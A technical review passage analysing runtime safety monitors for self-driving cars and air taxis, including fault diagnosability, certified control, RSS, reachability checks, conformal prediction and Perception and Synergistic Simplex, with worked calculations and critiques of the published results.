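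Diagnosability is the largest number of simultaneous faults that the monitor can always identify correctly. In the three-module example it is one. The concept comes from 1960s research on computers whose processors test each other. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) illustrates it with five processors in a ring, each of which tests the next. Healthy processors report correctly, while faulty ones may report anything. If only processor 1 is faulty, processor 5 reports the fault. But if processor 2 is also faulty and passes processor 3, the results can look the same, so the ring can identify only one fault. Identifying $t$ faults requires at least $2t+1$ processors, with at least $t$ others testing each one, and a further condition on how the tests are spread. Healthy processors must therefore be in the majority, as in any voting scheme.

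The weakness is also the same as in voting, because two networks trained on similar data can miss the same trailer, and a comparison between them then passes. In the three-module example, the merged list would omit the trailer too, so both tests would pass and the fault would go undetected.

Antonante and colleagues allow for this by defining three grades of test. The ideal test fails whenever any fault it covers is active. A weaker kind may pass if all of those faults are active at once. (The printed definition of this kind swaps "pass" and "fail", but the explanation beside it is right.) The weakest kind may pass whenever there is a fault, and is guaranteed only never to raise a false alarm.

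The guarantee depends on the grade of test. Their Apollo monitor has a diagnosability of five with ideal tests, three with the weaker kind and zero with the weakest. Their deterministic experiments assumed the weakest kind, which is the most realistic, so there was no guarantee of identifying even one fault.

A probabilistic version gives each test a chance $p_{d,i}$ of detecting fault $i$ and a chance $p_{a,i}$ of a false alarm, both learned from examples. It then searches for the most probable set of faults. The chance that a test passes is

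$$\Pr(\text{pass}\mid f)=\prod_i (1-p_{d,i})^{f_i}(1-p_{a,i})^{1-f_i}.$$

This formula is wrong about the most dangerous case, in which both detectors miss the same trailer and the comparison always passes. With a detection chance of 90% and a false-alarm chance of 5%, the formula gives the comparison a 1% chance of passing when both detectors are faulty, lower than the 9.5% it gives when only one is.

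### The Apollo experiments

The Apollo monitor covered LiDAR, camera and radar detectors and a fusion module. It checked for 16 failure modes using 18 tests, which compared every pair of outputs for missing obstacles, wrong positions and wrong classes. Antonante and colleagues ran it in the LGSVL simulator in ten difficult scenarios, including an overturned truck, a hidden pedestrian and two turkeys, and varied the time of day and the weather. Sampling every 0.3 seconds, they collected 1,650 samples, about eight minutes of driving, and kept 165 for the final test.

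They compared their methods with two crude ones. One blames everything that a failed test covers. The other ranks the modules by reliability in advance and blames the lower-ranked module. The table gives the accuracy of each, averaged over all failure modes for identification, and over separate verdicts on modules and outputs for detection:

| Method | Identifying the faults | Detecting that there is a fault |
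|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 76.7% |
| Reliability ranking | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Deterministic | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Blame everything | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The probabilistic method identified faults best, but it beat a fixed ranking by less than one percentage point. (The paper's text gives 96.7% as the method's overall accuracy, but that figure covers module outputs alone.) About 85% of the faults the method reported were real, and it found only 67% of the faults that occurred. It was worse at detection because it can dismiss a failed test as a false alarm. A monitor used to decide whether to brake needs detection more than identification, and Antonante and colleagues agree that a simple method is good enough for detection.

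In another scenario, a deer crossed the road and the radar detected it, but the camera did not. The monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, when the car needed about 1.4 seconds to stop, but the car still hit the deer because the monitor doesn't prescribe a response. The alarm also stopped for a time after the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the LiDAR's. The LiDAR and camera detectors both missed the deer, so their outputs matched, and the alarm didn't resume until the radar detected it again. Over ten repetitions in varied light and weather, the first alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, and there were no false alarms.

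Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test could consider that a deer is unlikely to vanish. Another remedy would be a detector with provable limits. The LiDAR may well have been receiving reflections from the deer that the network misinterpreted, and an algorithm such as Depth Clustering might have found it. The coverage check in Perception Simplex also compares two detectors, but it treats one as correct within known conditions, so it can act on a disagreement without a majority.

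Fault identification is still useful for repairs, investigations and choosing a response. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) applies it to automated shuttles. The framework records dependencies between components. When localization fails, it sets the verdict on perception to "ignore" because perception depends on localization, so the operator sees one fault instead of a cascade. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) predicts what perception would output under each suspected fault, and uses the robot's control inputs to make those faults easier to tell apart. That could help where passive results are ambiguous, as with two failed tests in the three-module example, although a car close to an obstacle has little room for exploratory manoeuvres.

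### Evidence for every action

Perception Simplex gives the safety layer a simple perception system of its own. Chow and colleagues considered that design for their own monitor and rejected it. They want a monitor to have three properties:

- **Verifiable:** it is small and simple enough to prove correct.
- **Tolerant:** it intervenes only when the planned action is dangerous.
- **Sensitive:** it prevents collisions, and does not merely soften them, across a wide range of ordinary conditions.

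A monitor that never lets the car move (perfectly sensitive) or never intervenes (perfectly tolerant) is trivial to verify. A monitor that is both sensitive and tolerant has to distinguish dangerous situations from harmless ones, which Chow and colleagues argue requires perception too complex to verify.

Their example is falling snow, which reflects laser light. A monitor that ignores small groups of nearby points may also ignore a motorcycle, while one that reacts to them brakes for snowflakes. If the monitor runs an algorithm to distinguish the two, somebody has to verify that algorithm. They classify existing systems the same way. Automatic emergency braking is not sensitive, because it may brake too late to prevent a crash. Monitors that use the car's full perception system can be tolerant and sensitive but are probably not verifiable.

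This argument rests on examples, and its conclusion is only that the conflict seems inevitable. The results for Perception Simplex fit it fairly well. Bansal and colleagues have a proof for the central step of their detector, but the vehicle usually stopped for an undetected obstacle in the next lane, which is poor tolerance. The guarantee also covers only stationary obstacles at moderate speeds, which limits its sensitivity. Whether the design is sensitive enough depends on how wide a "wide range" has to be. It could reasonably satisfy a shuttle operator who never exceeds 40 km/h, but not a motorway driver.

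Chow and colleagues propose an alternative, certified control, in which the main controller sends the monitor a certificate for each action. The certificate contains the proposed action and the sensor readings that show it is safe. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can select readings but cannot forge them. The monitor only has to check the certificate, and checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, just as multiplying two primes is easier than factoring their product.

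A certificate for driving straight ahead consists of LiDAR points that cover a cross-section of the lane. The monitor checks three things:

1. Every point is at least the stopping distance away.
2. The points reach from one edge of the lane to the other, and from bottom to top.
3. No gap between neighbouring points exceeds a fixed size.

If all three hold, nothing wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. The controller may use any method to remove snowflakes. If it mistakes a branch for snow and removes it, the monitor rejects the certificate because there is a hole where the branch was.

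The checking program has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller functions that prepare the certificate. Chow and colleagues shortened it from 82 lines in their 2020 version by making the controller sort the points in advance. They proved the short program correct by hand, and an automated solver confirmed that the checks imply the safety property for certificates of up to 100 points. In tests on a one-tenth-scale car, the monitor accepted a clear path through falling confetti and rejected one where the controller had filtered out plastic cables. These demonstrations don't give an error rate.

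The guarantee depends on the size of the permitted gaps. One setting rules out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 m, or 90 cm wide at 96 m, the stated stopping distance from 70 mph. At that distance, the certificate would rule out a car but not a motorcycle. Thin horizontal objects, such as a parking barrier, can lie entirely between two rows of beams.

The scheme also needs reflections from beyond the stopping distance. Suppose a sensor 2 m above a level road sends out a beam that passes 1.5 m above the road at 96 m. That beam reaches the ground 384 m away, out of range for many LiDARs. On an open road, there may be nothing closer to reflect it, so the controller would have no evidence that the upper part of the lane is clear, and the monitor would stop the car. Tests on a model car would probably not reveal this problem because its stopping distances are short.

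The same strictness is an advantage in fog, where Perception Simplex can treat a lack of reflections as an open road. Certified control intervenes because it has no certificate. It might also have reacted at Tempe, where the pedestrian would have left a gap in the certificate regardless of how the software classified her. At 20 m/s and with braking of 7.5 m/s², the car came within stopping distance of her about 1.3 seconds before impact, when she was already partly in its path. A monitor with no delay could only just have stopped the car in time.

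A bug in the controller can also produce a bad certificate for a safe action. Chow and colleagues argue that stopping is reasonable when the software has failed, but admit that this is harder to defend where stopping is risky. They also assume that the controller can provide evidence for its decisions, which excludes an end-to-end driving model unless another program can assemble that evidence.

The monitor still assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that the reported lane position is correct. To check the lane position, Chow and colleagues designed a second certificate, which contains a camera image and the proposed lane lines. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel, are a legal distance apart and match markings in the image. The check caught several lane errors in recorded drives, but it also rejected valid lanes when queuing cars hid the markings or the paint had faded.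 Each check took 0.18 seconds, which is too slow for a production car. A third certificate adds LiDAR points to prove that the lines lie on the ground, because sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane marking. This version relies on the controller's estimate of where the ground is.

### Checks on the planned trajectory

The guarantees of Perception Simplex and the LiDAR certificate cover the road as it is now and assume that nothing will move into the vehicle's path. Other monitors handle traffic by making explicit assumptions about what other drivers can do. The best known is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017.

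RSS contains rules for several situations, of which the simplest is following another car. Suppose the car in front, travelling at $v_f$, brakes as hard as any car can, at $b_f$. The car behind is travelling at $v_r$. In the worst case it accelerates at $a$ throughout its response time $\rho$, and then brakes at only $b_r$, the weakest braking that the rule allows. The safe distance is the difference between how far the two cars travel before they stop:

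$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\; v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right).$$

With a stationary obstacle ahead ($v_f=0$) and no acceleration, this becomes $v\rho+v^2/(2b)$, the equation behind the safe speed limit in Perception Simplex.

For two cars at 30 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration of up to 2 m/s², the safe distance depends heavily on how hard each car can brake. If both brake at 7.5 m/s², it is 19 m. If the front car can brake at 8 m/s² and the rear car at only 6 m/s², it is 39 m. If wet tyres reduce the rear car's braking to 5 m/s², it is 55 m. Optimistic braking values weaken the safety guarantee, but cautious ones leave a gap that other drivers will cut into.

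Chow and colleagues summarize RSS as ensuring that no accident will occur if every road user meets their responsibilities. This lets an automated car share the road without planning for every possible kind of bad driving. It also partly addresses the worry about emergency stops, because a following driver who keeps the RSS distance has room to stop. If a driver follows too closely and hits the car, RSS assigns responsibility to that driver but does not prevent the collision.

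Online reachability checks use a more general calculation. For each road user, the monitor computes every position that the person or vehicle could reach in the next few seconds, given limits on acceleration. It approves a plan only if the car's own path avoids all of these regions. In a straight line, an object at position $s$ with speed $v$ and acceleration of at most $a$ in either direction will be somewhere in the interval

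$$\left[s+vt-\tfrac12at^2,\; s+vt+\tfrac12at^2\right]$$

after $t$ seconds, provided that the lower limit stops moving once the object could have come to rest. Althoff and Dolan applied this kind of verification to automated road vehicles in 2014. The collision-risk test in Perception Simplex is a rough version of it.

The regions grow quickly. With $a=8$ m/s², the interval is 72 m long after 3 seconds, so a car that waited until its whole planned path was clear of them would never join a busy road. Online checks therefore verify a short stretch of the plan followed by a fallback manoeuvre, usually braking to a stop. The car drives the stretch only if both the stretch and the fallback are safe. Meanwhile it looks for the next stretch with its own fallback, and if it finds none in time, it carries out the stored fallback.

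Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s behind a cyclist who is riding at 5 m/s and could brake at 4 m/s². The cyclist will cover at least 3.1 m before stopping. If the car drives on for half a second and then brakes at 7.5 m/s², it covers 6 m and then 9.6 m, so the monitor approves the next half-second only if the gap is at least 12.5 m. Suppose the gap is 12.5 m and the cyclist keeps going at the same speed. After half a second the gap is 9 m, and the monitor rejects any further driving at 12 m/s. The stored fallback, braking at 7.5 m/s², is still safe because the car needs 9.6 m to stop and will have at least 12.1 m. Each approved step ends with a safe stop still available, so by induction the car always has one, as long as the assumed limits on the cyclist's motion are right.

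This approach could have helped at Tempe. A reachability check that allowed every object to move at walking pace would have shown that the pedestrian could reach the car's path, without having to predict what she would do. The check would have had to ignore the label "static", which a monitor that accepts the software's classification would not do.

RSS and reachability checks cannot recover an object that perception has missed. At Mountain View, an RSS monitor using the Tesla's own object list would have had no distance to enforce and would have allowed the acceleration towards the barrier. A planner can allow for hidden road users by assuming there is a car just beyond every blind corner, but that doesn't help with a visible obstacle that perception reports as open road. Chow and colleagues propose adding RSS rules to their certificates. A reachability check could also take its obstacles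 from a verifiable detector, but it would need verified speeds as well as positions, or would have to assume the worst-case speed for every obstacle.

### Guarantees that hold most of the time

A statistical monitor provides a guarantee that holds with a stated probability, not in every case. It can therefore cover neural networks that nobody knows how to verify, but the probability applies to a particular population of situations.

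Antonante and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for their fault monitors. If a monitor makes $\hat h$ mistakes per sample on $n$ independent samples, and there are $N$ failure modes, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true average is no more than

$$\hat h + N\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 16 failure modes and an accuracy of 93.3%, the probabilistic monitor made about 1.1 mistakes per sample. For 165 test samples and 95% confidence, the bound's second term adds 1.7, so the bound is about 2.8 mistakes. The paper reports smaller bounds, mostly under one mistake, for modules and outputs separately. The bounds for outputs seem to require more samples than the test set contained, and most of the other samples had already been used to train the monitors. The theorem does not hold for training samples, because a monitor does better on examples it has seen. It also requires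 independent samples, and samples taken 0.3 seconds apart in the same scenario are not independent.

Conformal prediction is a popular way to obtain such statements for any trained model. An engineer runs the model on $n$ labelled examples that it has not trained on and records an error score for each. To limit failures to a fraction $\alpha$, the engineer sorts the scores and takes the one in position

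$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as the margin. The next error will stay within that margin with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof is short. If the new example comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to occupy any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest $k$ is at least $k/(n+1)$.

For example, a network might estimate the distance to the car ahead in 999 images, with $\alpha$ set to 1%. If the 990th smallest overestimate is 1.4 m, the vehicle subtracts 1.4 m from every estimate. The result needs no assumptions about how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

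A 99% guarantee is weak for a car. At ten images a second, a 1% failure rate means 360 failures an hour, and they may come in a row. The probability is also an average over all images. If one image in 200 shows a pedestrian at night, the network could be wrong about all of them without violating the guarantee. Missed obstacles are a separate problem because they have no distance estimate to correct. If the engineer counts a miss as an infinite error and the network misses more than 1% of the examples, the margin becomes infinite.

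Stricter targets need more data. The method gives a finite margin only if $\alpha$ is at least $1/(n+1)$, so a failure rate of one in ten million requires about ten million labelled examples. Proving safety by mileage has the same problem, with miles instead of labelled examples.

The guarantee also fails when conditions change. Suppose the engineer collected the examples in dry weather, and in rain the errors exceed 1.4 m in 15% of images. If it rains for a fifth of the driving, the overall failure rate is $0.8\times1\%+0.2\times15\%$, or 3.8%. The margin calculation does not reveal the change. Adaptive versions of the method widen the margin after each failure and can keep the long-run failure rate near its target even as conditions shift. But they require detecting each failure, and a moving car has no labels to check its predictions against.

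A deterministic guarantee also fails when its conditions aren't met, just as the detectability model fails in fog. But its conditions are physical, such as a beam returning from the road, and a vehicle can sometimes measure them. It is much harder to check, while driving, whether new data come from the same source as the calibration data.

### Safe commands that cannot finish the trip

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) covers commands that are safe for the next few seconds but make the trip impossible, for instance by skipping a required stop, entering a forbidden zone or using up the remaining fuel.

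Their monitor simulates each command several steps ahead. It tracks the vehicle's motion and its progress through the task, and rejects the command if any predicted step is unsafe or leaves the task impossible. A fallback controller then slows the vehicle and keeps it in its lane. They tested the monitor in highway-env, a simple driving simulator, by injecting faults into the route commands in 108 runs per method:

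| Method | Runs that completed the task | Runs that entered a forbidden zone |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 31% |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety | 44% | 31% |
| Monitor of current task status | 44% | 29% |
| Monitor with look-ahead | 73% | 15% |

The Simplex monitor had no information about the route, so it could hardly have done better. A more informative comparison is with the current-status monitor, which detected many violations but usually too late to save the trip. Predicting one step ahead raised the completion rate to only 52%. Predicting four steps ahead raised it to 72%, and longer predictions added almost nothing. With no faults injected, the four-step monitor wrongly rejected 8% of feasible commands.

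In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the monitor had triggered the fallback controller, and 24 of those runs involved a failure of ordinary driving safety. They attribute this to a fallback controller that is too weak for dense traffic. The original Simplex architecture avoids the problem by switching only while a proven controller can still recover, but Tsai and Hariri's framework has no such proof. The framework also assumes that it has accurate information about the vehicle's position and the surrounding traffic, and a correct description of the task. The results come from one simple simulator and three random seeds, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to real roads.

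Progress still matters for a safety layer that can only brake, because a vehicle stuck beside an undetected obstacle passes every collision check but never arrives. A route monitor could detect that the trip had stalled, but getting the vehicle moving again would require better information about the obstacle.

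## Letting the two layers share information

A safety layer that can only brake slows the vehicle even when nothing is wrong, because the safe speed limit applies throughout the trip and has to allow for the weakest braking the vehicle might be capable of. When the mission layer misses an obstacle, the override often ends the trip, even if the obstacle is in the next lane or there is room to drive around it. Bansal and colleagues listed the brake-only response among the main limitations of Perception Simplex and made it the main focus of their later work.

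Both problems come from missing information. The safety layer has no up-to-date figure for the vehicle's braking and no data on lane markings, and the planner never receives the position of the obstacle that triggered the override. Connecting the components is easy, but it is harder to do so without making the guarantee depend on software that nobody can verify.

### Measuring the braking limit during the trip

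Dynamic confirmation replaces the fixed worst-case deceleration with a current estimate. Bansal and colleagues developed it for an air taxi that lands vertically. The air taxi's safe speed has the same formula as a car's, with $v$ as the speed of descent.

An air taxi slows its descent by producing more thrust than it needs to support its weight. If its mass is $m$, its engines can deliver a force of up to $F_{max}$, and wind or other disturbances add a force $\sigma$ (negative when it pushes downward), the greatest possible deceleration is

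$$a_{max}=\frac{F_{max}+\sigma}{m}-g.$$

No instrument measures $\sigma$ directly, so the safety layer's controller estimates it. Every 5 milliseconds, the controller uses a simple model of the vehicle's motion to predict the vertical speed, then calculates the disturbance that would explain the difference between the predicted and measured speeds. A filter removes rapid fluctuations such as sensor noise. The controller then puts the estimate into the formula and sends the result to the part of the safety layer that sets the speed limit.

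That part stores recent values in a sliding window and uses the lowest. So a gust that weakens braking lowers the speed limit at once, but the limit rises again only when the last low value has left the window. This suits disturbances that come in quick succession.

The fixed worst case assumed a 6 m/s wind, 10% extra mass and two simultaneous engine failures, which left a deceleration of 1.34 m/s². In simulated landings with disturbances equivalent to a 3 m/s wind, the dynamic estimate averaged 4.25 m/s². The safe speed was therefore about 78% higher, since it grows roughly with the square root of the deceleration. A descent from rest at 100 m took 34.2% less time. This is less than the roughly 44% saving expected at constant speed, because a vehicle spends much of a short descent speeding up and slowing down.

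There were no collisions. With an obstacle 50 m above the ground, directly below the air taxi, both versions stopped the vehicle before it reached the obstacle. The worst-case version stopped it further away because the vehicle could decelerate much harder than that version assumed. An obstacle 3 m to one side did not interrupt the landing. The tests had no mission layer, so the safety layer treated every obstacle it detected as one the mission layer had missed. Dynamic confirmation also doesn't help once the vehicle has stopped. If the obstacle stays in the way and the mission layer never detects it, the air taxi hovers until a person intervenes.

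The higher speed makes the guarantee weaker. Suppose a car with dynamic confirmation is travelling at the dry-road limit of 17.7 m/s when it reaches a wet surface where it can brake at only 5 m/s². The limit drops to 14.5 m/s immediately, but the car needs about 0.65 seconds and 10 m to slow down to it. If a missed obstacle comes within the guaranteed detection distance during that time, the car may be unable to stop. Bansal and colleagues call this a transient unsafe state and argue that a collision would require several precise conditions at once. They are probably right, but their argument relies on those conditions being unlikely to coincide, and a design that always assumed wet-road braking would not need that argument.

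The estimate can also be too high. The formula adds the current disturbance to the maximum thrust, which is correct for wind but not for a fault whose effect grows with thrust. Suppose a fault removes a quarter of the commanded thrust. In a steady descent, with the simulated vehicle's thrust limit, the formula would give a deceleration of 1.42 m/s², but the vehicle could achieve only 1.07 m/s².

Bansal and colleagues suggest that dynamic confirmation could also track road surfaces and worn brakes. This would be harder in a car than in an air taxi. An air taxi needs constant thrust to stay up, so its controller continually gets evidence about the forces on it. A car at a steady speed uses very little of its tyres' grip and moves in almost the same way on dry asphalt as on ice, so its controller would need some other evidence before it had to brake hard.

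### Giving the planner a second chance

*Synergistic Simplex*, from May 2026, adds links between the two layers in both directions. The link from the safety layer to the mission layer gives the planner a chance to find a safe alternative to braking:

1. The mission layer proposes an action. If the action passes the safety layer's check, the vehicle carries it out.
2. If it fails, the safety layer converts the violated constraint, such as the position of a missed obstacle, into a form the planner can use, and requests a new action.
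3. If the new action passes the same check, the vehicle carries it out.
4. Otherwise the safety layer applies its own safe action, which for a car is braking.

Perception Simplex is the special case in which the new action is always to brake.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the algorithm always returns a safe action, under three assumptions. The check must be sound, meaning that every action it passes satisfies the safety constraints, though it may also reject some safe actions. The vehicle must start in a set of states from which the safety layer always has a safe action that keeps the vehicle within the set. Finally, the conditions that the safety layer's algorithms require must hold at that moment, which excludes dense fog, for example.

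The proof has three cases, one for each action that the algorithm can return. The algorithm returns the planner's original proposal or its second attempt only if that action passed the check, so either is safe by the first assumption. The safety layer's own action is safe by the second assumption. The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works, so the planner can be a neural network.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions, and as stated it covers only one step at a time. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, 20 m from a missed obstacle, and the planner proposes to keep that speed for half a second. The car won't hit anything in that time, so the action satisfies a constraint that only forbids collisions. But by then the obstacle is 12.5 m away and the car needs 15 m to stop. The second assumption is that the safety layer's own actions keep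 the vehicle in the recoverable set, but nothing requires this of the planner's actions. The rule from the original Simplex architecture fixes this by accepting an action only if the simple controller could still recover afterwards.

The algorithm also sets no deadline for the planner's second attempt. If the safety layer waits half a second for an answer before it brakes, the delay in the speed formula rises from 0.01 to 0.51 seconds, and the limit falls from 17.7 to 14.4 m/s. To avoid lowering the limit, the safety layer could report the obstacle well before it must brake.

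A plan to steer around an obstacle is also much harder to check than a plan to brake. The safety layer has to establish that the neighbouring lane is clear, which means accounting for cars approaching quickly from behind. Bansal and colleagues leave the check abstract and assume that all obstacles are static, so somebody would still have to design a check for lane changes in traffic and prove it correct.

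### What the safety layer can safely borrow

Lane information would let the safety layer distinguish an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane from one in the next lane. But the lane detector is a neural network in the mission layer, and safety standards generally bar safety functions from using unverified outputs like the detector's. Bansal and colleagues therefore work out which mission-layer outputs the safety layer could use without losing its guarantee.

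They represent the driving software as a graph whose nodes are functions, such as lane detection or planning. An arrow from one function to another means the second depends on the first, so a fault can spread along the arrow with some probability. The arrows never form a loop, and every path ends at the same final function, which produces the plan or the driving command.

The safety layer may use a function that is independent of the mission layer's obstacle detector. The paper defines two functions as independent if no chain of arrows in its graph leads from one to the other in either direction. Lane detection qualifies because, although it may read the same sensors as obstacle detection, neither uses the other's results.

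Three probabilities describe the effect of sharing lane information. Let $f_1$ be the chance that a lane fault leads directly to an unsafe command, $f_2$ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and $f_3$ the chance that a lane fault makes the safety layer misjudge an obstacle. The table gives the probability of an unsafe command, with hypothetical values of $f_1=0.2$, $f_2=0.9$ and $f_3=0.5$:

| Faulty function | Mission layer alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
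|---|---|---|---|
| Lane detection | $f_1=0.20$ | $f_1=0.20$ | $f_1=0.20$ |
| Obstacle detection | $f_2=0.90$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Both | $f_1+f_2-f_1f_2=0.92$ | $f_1=0.20$ | $f_1+f_2f_3-f_1f_2f_3=0.56$ |

If only obstacle detection is faulty, both Simplex designs reduce the risk to zero, so Bansal and colleagues conclude that Synergistic Simplex preserves the guarantee of Perception Simplex. But if both functions are faulty, sharing lane information raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.56. Bansal and colleagues regard this case as outside the guarantee of either design and describe the extra risk as marginal. Their theorem proves only that the risk lies between that of Perception Simplex and that of the mission layer alone. If $f_3$ is 1, the safety layer provides no benefit when both functions are faulty.

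Whether the extra risk is marginal depends on how often the two faults coincide. Suppose each function fails in 1,000 of every million encounters with an obstacle. If the faults are unrelated, they coincide about once. The mission layer alone would then issue about 1,100 unsafe commands, and either Simplex design about 200. If instead a tenth of all missed obstacles come with a lane fault, there are 100 double faults. Perception Simplex, which keeps the layers separate, would still issue 200 unsafe commands. Synergistic Simplex would issue 236, which is 18% more but still far fewer than the mission layer alone.

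The safety layer may not use the output of any processing step upstream of the mission layer's obstacle detector. Suppose a network cleans up the LiDAR points before the detector receives them and deletes a trailer as noise. The mission layer misses the trailer, but a safety layer that works from the raw points still detects it and brakes. If the safety layer used the cleaned points, one fault could make both detectors miss the trailer. With the same chances of the fault spreading, the risk of both missing it would rise from zero to $0.9\times0.5=0.45$.

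Bansal and colleagues leave open whether the safety layer could use functions downstream of the obstacle detector, such as the planner. They exclude these functions for now because using them would create a loop, in which a fault could affect later cycles, and their graph does not represent time. Yet the original Perception Simplex already had such a link, because it tested each missed obstacle for collision risk against the vehicle's planned path, which comes from the mission layer. The new analysis would not allow that test until its graph represents time.

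### Tests in two simulators

In the driving tests, the safety layer used the lane estimates to divide the road into three zones. It braked for obstacles in the vehicle's own lane, released the throttle for obstacles in an adjacent lane, and ignored anything further away.

Bansal and colleagues tested this design in the same CARLA tests with replayed TransFuser++ commands in which Perception Simplex usually stopped for an obstacle in the next lane. They ran the mission layer alone, Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex ten times each per obstacle position, for a total of 60 runs.

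The 40 runs with a safety layer had no collisions, and none of them finished the route when the obstacle was in the vehicle's own lane. When the obstacle was in the neighbouring lane, Synergistic Simplex finished seven of ten runs, compared with one for Perception Simplex. Its completed runs still took about 15 seconds, because releasing the throttle slows the vehicle. Bansal and colleagues attribute the remaining emergency braking to the lane detector placing the obstacle slightly inside the vehicle's lane.

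The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Even if the ten runs were independent, seven completions would be compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and these runs replayed the same commands on the same kind of road. The comparison may also overstate the new design's advantage, because Perception Simplex treated the whole field of view as the vehicle's own lane in these tests, which is cruder than the original test against the planned path.

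The scenes were also easy, with daylight, clear weather, a good road and no traffic, although the LiDAR provided data only twice a second. More importantly, Bansal and colleagues assumed the lane estimates were correct and injected no lane faults, so the tests did not measure the risk that the new link adds.

The zones can cause a collision even when lane detection works perfectly. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s starts a four-second lane change, and the mission layer has missed a stationary obstacle 40 m ahead in the new lane. The safety layer is certain to detect the obstacle from about 21 m away, but the car is still in its old lane then, so the safety layer only releases the throttle. The car crosses the line after two seconds, which puts the obstacle in the braking zone only about 10 m ahead. The car needs 15 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at nearly 9 m/s. Perception Simplex would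 have braked at 21 m and stopped in time. The safety layer could prevent this by treating the lane the car is moving into as its own, but it would then need the planned path, which the analysis excludes.

TransFuser++ cannot accept constraints from the safety layer, so Bansal and colleagues tested the other link in nuPlan, a simulator for planners. The vehicle completed the route in 29 of the 39 runs (74%) that had a missed obstacle in its lane. The link worked when the planner started a lane change before the vehicle entered the safety layer's braking zone.

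This result is harder to interpret because the paper reports no runs of the same planner without the link. The paper contrasts it with the CARLA runs, none of which finished, but those used a different simulator and a mission layer that replayed fixed commands. The 74% might therefore reflect how readily this planner changes lanes as much as any benefit from the link.

No single driving system has run with both links. Bansal and colleagues argue that separate tests are valid because the two mechanisms are structurally independent, though they also want to test them together. The lane-change example shows why a joint test matters, since one link makes the planner more likely to steer into the next lane while the other makes the safety layer less responsive to obstacles there.

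### Lanes and obstacles from the same network

Bansal and colleagues state that lane detection and obstacle detection are independent in TransFuser++. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) describe the model's encoder, a large network that combines the image from a single camera with the LiDAR scan to produce a grid of numerical features. Several smaller output networks take this grid as input. One labels each patch of the scene, viewed from above, as road, lane marking, vehicle and so on. Another draws boxes around vehicles and pedestrians.

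The lane and obstacle outputs therefore share a backbone as well as sensors. Jaeger and colleagues first trained the encoder on these perception tasks together, then added the driving task and continued training. An error in the encoder, or an input unlike anything in its training data, can corrupt both outputs at once, which engineers call a common-cause fault.

The definition of independence does not exclude such faults. Lane detection and obstacle detection count as independent because no arrow runs between them, even though arrows lead from the encoder to both. A fault in the encoder can then spread through the lane output to the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues prohibit this kind of upstream fault when the link is direct.

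For example, low sun might wash out the camera image, causing the model to miss a stopped van and misplace a lane line by a metre, so that the van appears to be in the next lane. The safety layer detects the van with LiDAR but only releases the throttle. At 15 m/s, the car has 21 m of guaranteed warning and needs 15 m to stop, so it must start braking within about 0.4 seconds. If the lane error lasts longer than that, the car will hit the van. Perception Simplex would have braked without using the lane lines.

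The obstacle itself can also be the common cause, as when a van parked across a lane line hides the marking. The obstacle may also be unfamiliar to the model. Jaeger and colleagues note that the lanes in their simulated towns contained no static obstacles.

Outputs that share an encoder can still fail separately. Jaeger and colleagues show an earlier model, TransFuser, steering into the opposing lane although its map of the road was quite accurate. The error arose after the encoder, in the part that turned its features into a path. Engineers could measure how often lane and obstacle faults coincide by comparing the rate of lane errors in scenes where the model misses an obstacle with the rate in all scenes. Bansal and colleagues do not report this comparison.

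Perception Simplex defends the assumption mainly by comparing lane detection to brakes. It assumes that the brakes work, because no monitor can stop a car whose brakes have failed. It argues that correct lane detection is just as essential, since a car that cannot find its lane may drift into oncoming traffic whatever the safety layer does. On this view, the safety layer adds no new way to fail by using the lane output.

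The comparison works only if a lane fault is almost always dangerous in itself, meaning that $f_1$ is close to 1. The two Simplex designs then have nearly the same risk. But many lane faults are brief. A lane line that is a metre out of place for half a second may hardly affect the steering but can still prevent the safety layer from braking in time.

In TransFuser++, the comparison is weaker still. The part of the model that chooses the path takes its input directly from the encoder's features and from map points that mark the route. The lane labels are a by-product that helps train the encoder. A fault confined to the lane output might not affect the driving, so $f_1$ would be close to zero. With $f_2=0.9$ and $f_3=0.5$, a missed obstacle combined with such a fault would have no effect under Perception Simplex, but would have a 45% chance of causing an unsafe command under Synergistic Simplex.

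Brakes are also easier to trust than lane detection. Engineers can test them, inspect them for wear and fit a second circuit, and a brake failure is unlikely to have the same cause as a missed obstacle. Lane detection uses a neural network, the kind of component the safety layer was designed to guard against. Bansal and colleagues reasonably describe it as a comparatively mature task, but maturity describes typical performance and cannot support a deterministic guarantee.

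Synergistic Simplex has a narrower guarantee than Theorem 4 because it also requires the lane estimate to be correct. This tradeoff may be worthwhile, since operators are unlikely to accept a vehicle that stops for every undetected car parked nearby.

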